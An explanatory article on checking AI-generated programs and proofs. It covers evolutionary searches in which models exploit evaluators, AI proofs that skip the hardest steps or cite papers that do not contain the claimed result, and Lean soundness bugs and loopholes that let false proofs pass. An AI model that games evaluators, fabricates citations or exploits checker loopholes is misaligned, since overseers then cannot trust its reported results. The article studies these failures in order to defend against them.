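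In their own system, Vulcan, the language model writes only the formula that ranks cached objects and chooses which ready-made statistics to use, while code written by the developers stores the data. The model writes in a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, so the formula cannot corrupt memory or run forever. On some workloads, caches using the resulting rules lacked a requested object half as often as caches using existing rules. This is good evidence that a search can find useful programs without controlling its own memory accounting. The restrictions do not show that a rule will perform well on other workloads, so it still needs tests on held-out workloads.

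Google Cloud recommends fixing the random numbers, so that the same program always gets the same score, and running each program twice to confirm that its output does not change. This prevents a program from scoring well through a lucky run, but the search can still favour programs that happen to suit the fixed numbers. Kramár and colleagues instead trained each design from several random starting points. Averaging four independent runs halves the typical size of the noise but takes four times as much computation. A developer can combine the two approaches by using the same few starting points throughout the search and then scoring the winner on new ones.

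Google Cloud also suggests checking how long a program takes, because one that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. A very short runtime is a sensible warning sign for a scheduler, but this check could wrongly reject the programs in Bhan and colleagues' work that printed a stored grid. The guide gives no figures for how well any of its measures work.

### A second model as inspector

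Ishibashi and colleagues tested a different defence on the 26-circle problem. After the evaluator scored a program, a second AI agent read the code and rejected it if it seemed to exploit the evaluator. The agent rejected 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of those written by GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, a cheaper model.

Some programs certainly exploited the evaluator. Without the inspector, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded 10 billion, but the sum of the radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of their radii is greatest when they are all the same size.

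A simple rule can catch the most obvious cases. When Ishibashi and colleagues turned the inspector off and instead ignored scores above 3, the stronger model's best result was 2.63599 in both settings. With the inspector on, its best results were 2.63599 and 2.63110. These figures show no improvement from the inspector, although they write that it improved the results. Inspection also used part of a fixed computing budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs.

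The researchers did not measure how many legitimate programs the inspector rejected or how many it passed that exploited the evaluator. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it may have missed exploits in programs that the same model had written. But the cheaper model's highest scores were plausible even without an inspector, which suggests that this model did not produce the most blatant exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on one problem, with two runs in each setting.

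An exact check of the 26 circles would have made the inspector unnecessary. Inspectors are more useful for problems that have no exact check, but without one it is harder to find out how often the inspectors are wrong.

A model can also inspect the evaluator before the search begins. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes an agent that looks for known weaknesses in a new experiment. They say it found common weaknesses effectively, but they give no figures, and reward hacking remained common once the searches were running. Users often had to run a short trial, see how the best programs got their scores, fix the evaluator and start again. Kramár and colleagues similarly compared scores from a small run with held-out measures before they ran a larger one.

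## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose

An evaluator can count the lines in a network, but most mathematics is written as arguments in words and formulas, which no ordinary program can check. Authors leave out steps that they expect a specialist to fill in, so journals rely on expert referees. Referees who write a favourable report have found the argument convincing and checked some of its steps in detail, but they have rarely checked every step.

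Referees catch serious errors, but they also miss some. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix (Live Science, *'Proof by intimidation'*). The generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem about telling quantum states apart, had a published proof for years before anyone noticed a gap in it. Other researchers found a corrected proof, which Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) formalised in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein’s Lemma in Lean*.

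### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 300 pages of text that relied on about 40,000 lines of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005.

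The referees had found no fatal error, but there was too much for them to check. Their 99% figure was an expert impression, because there were hardly any similar proofs from which to estimate how often such judgements are right.

Hales responded by organising a project to write out the whole proof for proof assistants. The project finished in August 2014, after about 20 work-years, and produced around 500,000 lines, according to figures from Hales reported in The Indian Express. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 12 or 13 lines an hour, so for most proofs, formalising them this way would have taken far more work than refereeing them.

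### Why polished writing no longer helps

Referees with limited time use the writing as a guide. Clumsy writing that dwells on trivial points suggests that the author does not understand the subject, while a clear explanation of the main difficulty helps them see what to check most carefully. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." Ken Ono, who attended a closed meeting in 2025 where mathematicians tested OpenAI's o4-mini, acknowledged that the model's answers might be convincing but wrong.

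About 30 specialists graded AI-written proofs for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), and their reports repeatedly describe proofs that handle the routine parts in meticulous detail but pass over the hardest steps. Some proofs attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A referee who takes detail as a sign of care would therefore trust these proofs too much.

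### Ten research problems

In the first round of the First Proof project, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research, whose answers they knew but had never made public (*First Proof*, 2026). They gave everyone about a week to answer them. In their own trials, AI models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten questions, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

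OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions. When the answers came out, its chief scientist said that six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians were already pointing to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI listed only five as likely to be correct and conceded that its attempt at problem 2, which it had first thought likely correct, was wrong. OpenAI's staff had consulted experts and used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, though not necessarily for every problem. For some problems they also chose the best of several attempts, so the result does not show how often a single attempt would succeed.

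Trinh, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) report that Google's research agent Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, according to most of the experts who assessed it. The experts disagreed about one of the six, problem 8, which shows that referees can disagree even about a proof of a few pages.

The second round, in June, had tighter controls. The organisers ran four publicly available AI systems themselves on ten new problems and obtained 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees. At least one system got a passing grade on seven problems. The best attempts at two others needed major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining one.

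A solution could pass with errors if the referee thought any specialist could fix them so reliably that nobody would need to check the corrections. This is close to the standard for accepting a journal paper with minor revisions, and it is sensible for deciding whether the ideas work. It is much looser than the standard of a proof checker, which rejects a proof with any gap.

Grading the solutions was expensive compared with generating them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. If all 30 referees worked through both days of the grading meeting, they spent 60 expert-days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time on each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "a painful, thankless task".

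### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists it among the open problems settled with AI. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, it stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

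A program can count the pairs in any one arrangement, but no single count can disprove the conjecture, because it allows exceptions for small *n* and does not say how large *n* must be. A disproof needs a fixed δ and a construction that gives more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large *n*, so someone had to check the argument.

OpenAI invited several mathematicians to examine the result before the announcement, and they wrote a companion paper. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* says, citing other reports, that one of them was Thomas Bloom, who had publicly corrected an OpenAI claim about mathematics in 2025. A company choosing its own referees is ordinarily a reason for caution, but less so when they include a known critic.

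Other mathematicians have since used the result. OpenAI lists five later papers as subsequent research. One of them, by Bloom and three colleagues, argues that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers. Anyone who adapts an argument to a new problem has to read it closely, and may find a contradiction if it is wrong. Such use is better evidence than a single favourable report, although later authors who rely only on the final statement do not check its proof again.

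### A reversed condition

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten more results from an internal model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes 249 pages of manuscripts with Lean proofs for all ten. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

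One chapter concerns games in which two players, who cannot communicate, each answer a question and win if their answers fit together. Suppose the best strategy wins 90% of the time. If the players faced 100 games and treated each one separately, they would win them all about once in 38,000 attempts. But each player sees all of their own questions before answering any, so their answer in one game can depend on their questions in the others. The theorem states that the players' chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows, even if they share entangled quantum particles.

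An audit in August found a reversed condition in the written proof. Such a mistake can be harmless or can invalidate the proof. For example, "if *x* is at least 1, then *x*² is at least *x*" is true, but reversing the condition to "if *x* is at most 1" makes the claim false for *x* = ½. Correcting the condition is enough if the rest of the proof uses the claim only for numbers above 1, but if the proof uses it for ½, that step is unjustified.

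Later proofs suggest that the theorem is true, but they do not show that OpenAI's manuscript proves it correctly. Let ε be the gap between the players' best chance of winning one game and certainty, so ε = 0.1 in the example. In OpenAI's result, the rate of decay depends on the thirteenth power of ε. Song later improved this to the third power, which is ten billion times larger when ε = 0.1. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) also reaches the third power, using a different argument that borrows one component from Song.

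Human authors make similar mistakes. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the formalisation of a published theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a landmark result in quantum computing. The team found that a misprint had changed one of the theorem's conditions. The published version required a number *k* to be at least *md*, the product of two other quantities in the theorem, but a later step needed at least 400*md*. The team repaired this and several other faults, and the theorem's conclusion still held.

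Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the games theorem in 2016, was as qualified as anyone to referee OpenAI's chapter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), written the day after the release, he presumes that the proof is correct because a Lean version reportedly exists. He complains that the manuscript explains the routine setup at length but introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He writes that a paper like this would normally make him suspicious.

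His reaction shows how a Lean proof can change how experts use the prose. The Lean proof gave him good reason to believe the theorem before he had worked through the argument, but no assurance that the manuscript was correct. Lean checks only the code, and the translation into Lean may have corrected a mistake that remains in the manuscript.

According to Scientific American, experts who studied the ten results also said that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Proof checkers do not check for this, but referees normally consider whether a result is new and whose ideas it uses, as well as whether it is correct.

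### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction the other two relied on. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%, had been formalised in Lean. Understanding AI instead counts 706 results in the release.

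The withdrawal rate, three out of 722 (0.4%), counts only errors found within a day, so it is a poor estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong. The withdrawals show that manuscripts in the same release can fail together, so checking each family's central argument first would be more efficient than choosing manuscripts at random.

People have to check the other 419 results by reading them. At the First Proof rate of a day and a half each, refereeing them would take about 645 expert-days, or more than two and a half working years. The total could be much higher, because First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages. Each result also needs referees who know its field, which limits who can share the work.

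### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution, fully formalised in Lean, on 8 September 2026. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described his related work with Levent Alpöge. They published three results verified in Lean but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

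The main objection reported since then comes from a preprint that, according to The Indian Express, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, the Lean proof can still establish the theorem, provided that its formal statement matches the theorem. But it would not support the paper's argument, which referees would have to check in the usual way.

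Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, made the same distinction about another of Alpöge's proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that a formal version was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but that the work of understanding the written proof and connecting it to the formal one had just begun.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If it holds up, the answer will no longer depend on OpenAI's proof alone. OpenAI's solution cannot qualify for the prize before September 2028, because the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

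### Reading a random sample

When a proof is too long to read in full, reading a small random sample of its steps will probably miss an isolated error. If exactly one of 1,000 steps contains a fatal error, someone who reads 100 steps chosen at random has a 10% chance of reading the bad one. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to read 950 steps, which is almost the whole proof.

Even these figures assume that readers recognise the error when they reach it. If readers notice only 80% of the errors they read, the 10% falls to 8%.

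Sampling works better when there are many errors:

| Fatal errors in 1,000 steps | Chance of reading at least one in 100 random steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

Checking a random sample of a proof's steps can expose careless work, but it offers little protection against a single mistake in careful work. A reader who checks 300 of 1,000 steps and finds them all sound can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the proof contains at most eight bad steps. An upper bound on the failure rate can be good enough for software, because a program that fails once in a million runs may still be useful, but one bad step can leave a theorem without a proof.

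Referees improve the odds by choosing which steps to read. If an expert can pick out 100 steps that together account for 80% of the risk, reading them finds the error 80% of the time, compared with 10% for random reading. But AI-written proofs tend to treat the hardest steps briefly, which can mislead a referee about where the difficulty lies. A misled referee may do little better than one who reads steps at random. Any step that the proof omits also can't be in a sample of the written ones.

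### Making one error visible everywhere

Random checking can work if someone first rewrites the proof so that a single error affects almost all of it. In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to do this with *probabilistically checkable proofs*. The checker reads only a small fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

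The main idea comes from school algebra. A polynomial of degree *d*, such as a quadratic when *d* is 2, can equal zero at no more than *d* points unless it is zero everywhere. The rewriting uses this fact roughly as follows:

1. Give each of the 1,000 steps a numerical test whose result is 0 if the step is valid and some other number if it is not.
2. Find the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through all 1,000 results. If every step is valid, this polynomial is zero everywhere.
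3. Write out its values at a million points. If even one step is invalid, at most 999 of these values can be zero.
4. Look at one of the million values at random. With one bad step, it is nonzero at least 99.9% of the time.

In the original proof, one random check would have found the error 0.1% of the time. A real system also has to stop a dishonest author from writing a million zeros, so the checker makes further random comparisons to test whether the values come from a polynomial and whether that polynomial matches the steps.

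The method needs a formal proof because step 1 requires an exact rule for deciding whether each proof step is valid, and no such rule exists for phrases like "it follows by standard arguments". It therefore can't help a referee check a manuscript written in English. Anyone who has a formal proof can usually have a computer check every line, which is simpler than using this method and leaves no chance of missing an invalid step. One reader of Computational Complexity commented that Lean had made the theorem behind these proofs obsolete for checking mathematics. The method could still help someone with too little computing power to run the full check.

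### Language models as graders

The First Proof results give reasons for caution about replacing referees with language models, even though a model can read prose and never runs out of time. OpenAI used ChatGPT for verification and still misjudged problem 2. In the second round, the academic teams' systems tried to check their own citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still saw many failures. Nature also reported that models invented facts even when explicitly told to check their references.

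These cases show that checking proofs with a model can fail, but they do not give a false-pass rate. Measuring that rate requires proofs that experts have already judged. First Proof published its 39 graded solutions along with the referees' reports, so anyone can compare a model's verdicts with the referees'. But the sample is small. If 20 of the solutions were wrong and a model rejected all 20, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. As with AI-written tests, the comparison should also count the sound proofs that the model rejects.

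The way people use a grader matters as much as its error rate. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of flawed proofs, and its errors on different drafts are independent. If an AI agent keeps submitting new flawed drafts, the chance that the model accepts at least one of the first 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An agent that revises each draft in response to the grader's objections may get a flawed proof accepted sooner, by learning which gaps the grader overlooks. The grader then guides the agent's search, as an evaluator does when software is evolved.

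## What a proof checker certifies

An agent that keeps submitting flawed proofs will eventually get one past a fallible grader, but no number of attempts will get one past a checker that accepts only valid proofs. Someone who relies on such a checker can ignore how the agent found the proof and how often it failed first. Proof checkers come close to this ideal, but they are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, researchers found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs.

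### How Lean checks a three-line theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that, for any two statements *p* and *q*, if "*p* and *q*" holds then so does "*q* and *p*". The other two lines are *tactics*, instructions for building a proof. The first assumes "*p* and *q*" and names the assumption `h`. The second takes the two halves of `h` and puts them together in the opposite order. Lean turns these instructions into a *proof term*, an explicit expression that contains the whole argument:

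```lean
fun p q h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The kernel treats the statement as a type and checks that the proof term has that type, much as a compiler checks ordinary code against its declared types. Here `h` proves "*p* and *q*", so `h.1` proves *p* and `h.2` proves *q*. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ therefore proves the required statement, "*q* and *p*". If the last line had ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the pair would prove "*p* and *q*", and Lean would reject it.

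The tools used to find the term don't have to be reliable. A faulty tactic or a language model's bad guess produces a term of the wrong type, or no term. The kernel can stay small because it contains only the machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains.

A longer proof has more steps, but they follow the same rules, so a small checker can verify a proof of any length. The kernel that accepts `and_flip` also accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking time doesn't depend only on length, because a short proof can require the kernel to compute an enormous number. In September, Lean (2026) introduced a default limit of 128 MB on the size of any whole number the kernel computes.

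### The trusted base

Someone who relies on the kernel's verdict is trusting all of the following:

- The statement and the definitions it uses. With a wrong definition of "prime", a file can contain a valid proof of the wrong theorem.
- The axioms.
- The kernel, including both its code and the logic that the code implements.
- The compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, the libraries the kernel calls, and Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs.
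- The hardware.

Lean has three standard axioms, and most mathematicians accept all of them:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other, so a proof can replace one with the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that things become equal when one groups them together as equivalent. For example, 1 and 13 are different numbers but the same hour on a 12-hour clock.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type that has at least one, without giving a rule for finding it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

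Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it relies on. For `and_flip` the list is empty. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which then appears in the list and shows that the work is unfinished.

Another entry to look for is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means that the proof uses a result calculated by compiled code rather than by the kernel. This is faster, but it adds Lean's compiler and every hand-optimised replacement for a library function to the trusted base. Harmonic, an AI company, used this shortcut in proofs it announced in July 2025 for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had to review each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

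The lower layers can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its check marks beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel's rules. Lean's September release fixed this function, which could use memory that the runtime had already freed. Since that release, Lean has also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to false results in rare cases.

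A proof about a program covers its source code, not the machine code that people run. According to Lean, an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing its output always returns the original data. *Who watches the watchers* reports that an AI agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

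### Why compiling is not enough

A Lean file is a program, and parts of it run while Lean compiles it. A file can define new tactics, and their code can do almost anything other software can, including deleting files. The file can also change what the symbols in a theorem's statement mean. It can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending the proof to the kernel, and one debugging option turns the kernel's check off.

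In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss replied to Rute (2025) with a list of earlier cases of this kind. In 2023, for instance, Jannis Limperg used such code to write a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not expose. In Lean, `False` is a statement that should have no proof. Because anything follows from a contradiction, someone who can prove `False` can prove every other statement.

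AI systems can find such loopholes without anyone intending it. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, where a tactic called `apply?` sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` when it failed and gave no warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the problem. The cache-compression programs that kept every token also passed a faulty check.

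The Lean manual accordingly classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

| Check | Problems it adds protection against | Problems that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles without errors or warnings | Gaps in the theorem's own proof; ordinary bugs in tactics | Gaps in earlier theorems; extra axioms |
| `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms | Unfinished proofs anywhere in the chain; extra axioms | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
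| `lean4checker` runs the compiled proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Corrupted compiled files; altered notation; attacks on the computer during compilation |
| Comparator compares an exported proof with a fixed statement | Altered notation; attacks during compilation | A wrong statement; bugs in the kernel, the sandbox or Comparator itself |

### Comparator and SafeVerify

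Comparator comes from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. It separates the statement, which someone has to trust, from the proof, which nobody does:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what hostile code can do.
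3. An exporter writes out the proof term and everything it depends on in a plain format. The exported proof is inert data, so it cannot run code as a Lean file can.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator runs the exported proof through the kernel. It also confirms that the theorem matches the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms.

A submitted file could redefine addition so that 2 + 2 = 5 is true, and the theorem would still look like a result about ordinary numbers. Comparator checks the submitted statement against the one in the challenge file, where addition has its usual meaning. The two statements don't match, so the submission fails.

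SafeVerify, an earlier tool, works in much the same way. It compares the submission with a reference file, allows only the standard axioms and rechecks the proofs with the kernel. However, it reads Lean's compiled files directly and leaves the user to isolate the compilation. This is a risk because an attacker may be able to corrupt a compiled file so that the program misreads it.

In May 2025, months before Comparator appeared, Rute wrote that a standard checker could reject some valid proofs it was unable to handle but should never accept an invalid one, and that developers should treat accepting an invalid proof as seriously as a kernel bug. This is the right priority for a checker that AI agents will use thousands of times, because wrongly rejecting a proof creates some extra work, but a loophole can become the easiest way for agents to succeed.

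Comparator has its own trusted base. Instructions for a benchmark on Reservoir, Lean's package index, tell users to install exact versions of the sandbox, the exporter and Comparator, because an altered copy of any of them could defeat the check.

### Bugs that let false proofs through

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of `False`. Lean's developers fixed at least five between July and September 2026, four in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it.

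| Date of fix | Fault | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted some definitions containing variables that nothing defined | Comparator was not vulnerable |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on unused parameters in certain data types | Comparator and lean4lean were vulnerable; nanoda did not have this bug |
| September | The kernel's answer about whether two expressions were equal could depend on which comparisons it had made before | nanoda caught both known exploits |
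| September | The kernel allowed some proofs to reveal data that should stay hidden | nanoda had the same bug; lean4lean probably did not |
| September | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were safe |

The fourth fault was a gap in the kernel's rule against reading data out of proofs. Lean needs the rule because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a file could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another, then read the numbers back, it could be used to prove that 0 = 1. The kernel failed to apply the rule when it could not work out a certain type.

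AI helped people find all five faults. According to Lean, Patrick Hulin discovered the first with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three September faults after using the company's internal models.

The second bug became public after Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to their account quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They confirmed that the bug could also defeat Comparator,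 which used the flawed kernel.

None of these bugs is known to have invalidated a theorem that mathematicians had accepted. The September bugs all required deliberately constructed input, and the July bugs required special code that passes definitions to the kernel in ways ordinary files do not. Lean's developers also rebuild Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, with new versions of Lean, so the proof of any library theorem that depended on one of the bugs would probably fail after they fixed the bug.

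Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle, among many others. By 2020, people had found an average of about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. The kernel's design affects the risk. Lean's kernel processes definitions of new data types itself, so a mistake there can produce a false theorem. Isabelle's standard logic builds most data types out of simpler definitions and proofs, so a mistake in the code that builds them normally just makes a proof fail.

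*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who examined Kumar's file could find the trick, and so could Claude. Its author has still bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The Collatz claim was easy to doubt because it was so famous. An exploit hidden among millions of lines supporting a plausible result would attract less suspicion and be harder to find.

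### Using more than one kernel

Because exported proofs are plain data, anyone can write another program to check them. Chris Bailey's nanoda is an independent kernel written in Rust. Mario Carneiro's Lean4lean is written in Lean itself and can check all of Mathlib. Carneiro (2024) found in *Lean4Lean* that it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Lean's developers also run a public site where people can submit their own kernels.

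Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The 2026 bugs only partly support this. According to the developers, four of the five affected nanoda or similar kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, and nanoda shared one of those four. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because Carneiro had carried over its handling of data types from the official kernel. Separately written kernels can contain the same mistakes, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

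Using two kernels with unrelated bugs is not enough protection against an attacker, who can choose an invalid proof that triggers a bug in each, even if a random one would rarely pass both. The Collatz file did this. The official kernel never inspected a certain expression, while an older version of nanoda inspected it but did not detect that it was invalid.

Kumar thought the combination was a coincidence, although he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. A second kernel still makes an attack harder, because one bug is no longer enough. Lean's developers say that exported proofs can still trigger some of the kernel bugs, which can make Comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user also runs an external checker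 such as nanoda.

### Checkers that come with a correctness proof

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a checker can never accept a false theorem. One way to do this is to translate its logic into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics:

1. Interpret every type as a set and every value of that type as a member of the set.
2. Interpret a true statement as a set with one member and a false statement as the empty set.
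3. Prove that every rule of the logic respects this translation, so that any proof the rules allow corresponds to a member of the statement's set.
4. Conclude that no proof of `False` exists, because it would have to be a member of the empty set.
5. Prove that the checker's code accepts only what the rules allow.

The first four steps concern the logic and the fifth concerns the program. Carneiro completed a pen-and-paper consistency proof for Lean's logic in 2019, but *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) reports that nobody had formalised the proof by January 2026. Carneiro says his work on proving lean4lean correct had already exposed a soundness bug in Lean, which the developers then fixed.

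According to Mint, two newer checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, had formal proofs by November that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Candle, a verified checker that Kumar co-wrote, uses a simpler logic than Lean's. Its correctness proof covers the machine code, so users do not also have to trust a compiler.

These proofs reduce the trusted base but cannot eliminate it. A proof based on set theory assumes that set theory is consistent, and a proof covering Lean's full logic also needs larger sets than the standard axioms of set theory can guarantee. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians worry about this, and a contradiction in set theory would affect far more than Lean.

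The practical assumptions are more likely to fail. The correctness theorem has to describe the program that people run, including the part that reads the exported file. The hardware always remains in the trusted base, and so do the compiler and runtime if the proof covers only source code. Another checker must also have accepted the correctness proof, and a bug in that checker could in theory have let a false proof through, though only if the people who wrote the proof triggered it, by accident or on purpose.

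### OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI released ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026 in a form that lets other people check the proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes an accompanying file that lists twelve main results and gives, for each one, the name of the Lean theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Someone who trusts the checker can therefore start with twelve formal statements instead of the 249 pages of manuscripts.

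According to noze, the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no calculations that rely on Lean's compiler. The release lists only Lean's three standard axioms and includes challenge files for Comparator, so other people can repeat the check under stricter conditions. Noze misleadingly calls Comparator an independent kernel. Comparator isolates the proof and keeps the statement fixed, but guarding against bugs in Lean's kernel also requires a second kernel such as nanoda.

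Some formal statements take more reading to check than others. The result on Ramsey numbers, which needs only short definitions, concerns how many points there must be before colouring the lines between them with *k* colours always produces a triangle of a single colour. The first chapter, on packing spheres in high dimensions, takes 25 pages to prove that LP_*d*^(1/*d*) approaches √(e/2π), or about 0.658, as the dimension *d* grows. In OpenAI's manuscript, LP_*d* is the best upper limit that a particular method can give on the share of space the spheres fill. A reader of the Lean version can skip the proof but has to confirm that the formal definition of LP_*d* matches the manuscript's, including its use of Fourier transforms and the volume of a ball.

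At release, the file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so people still needed to check that the formal statements matched the mathematical claims. OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems its model tried and failed to solve. That number would help people judge how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are valid.

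The release came four days after the fix for the Collatz bug and about six weeks before the September fixes, so a check made on release day used a kernel with three faults that nobody had yet reported. Anyone can rerun the same proofs through a repaired kernel and a current version of nanoda, which takes far less effort than asking referees to repeat their work each time someone discovers a common mistake.

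## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians ran these checkers on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them had read. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for any number *s* greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann studied this function for complex numbers in 1859. The hypothesis states that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on.

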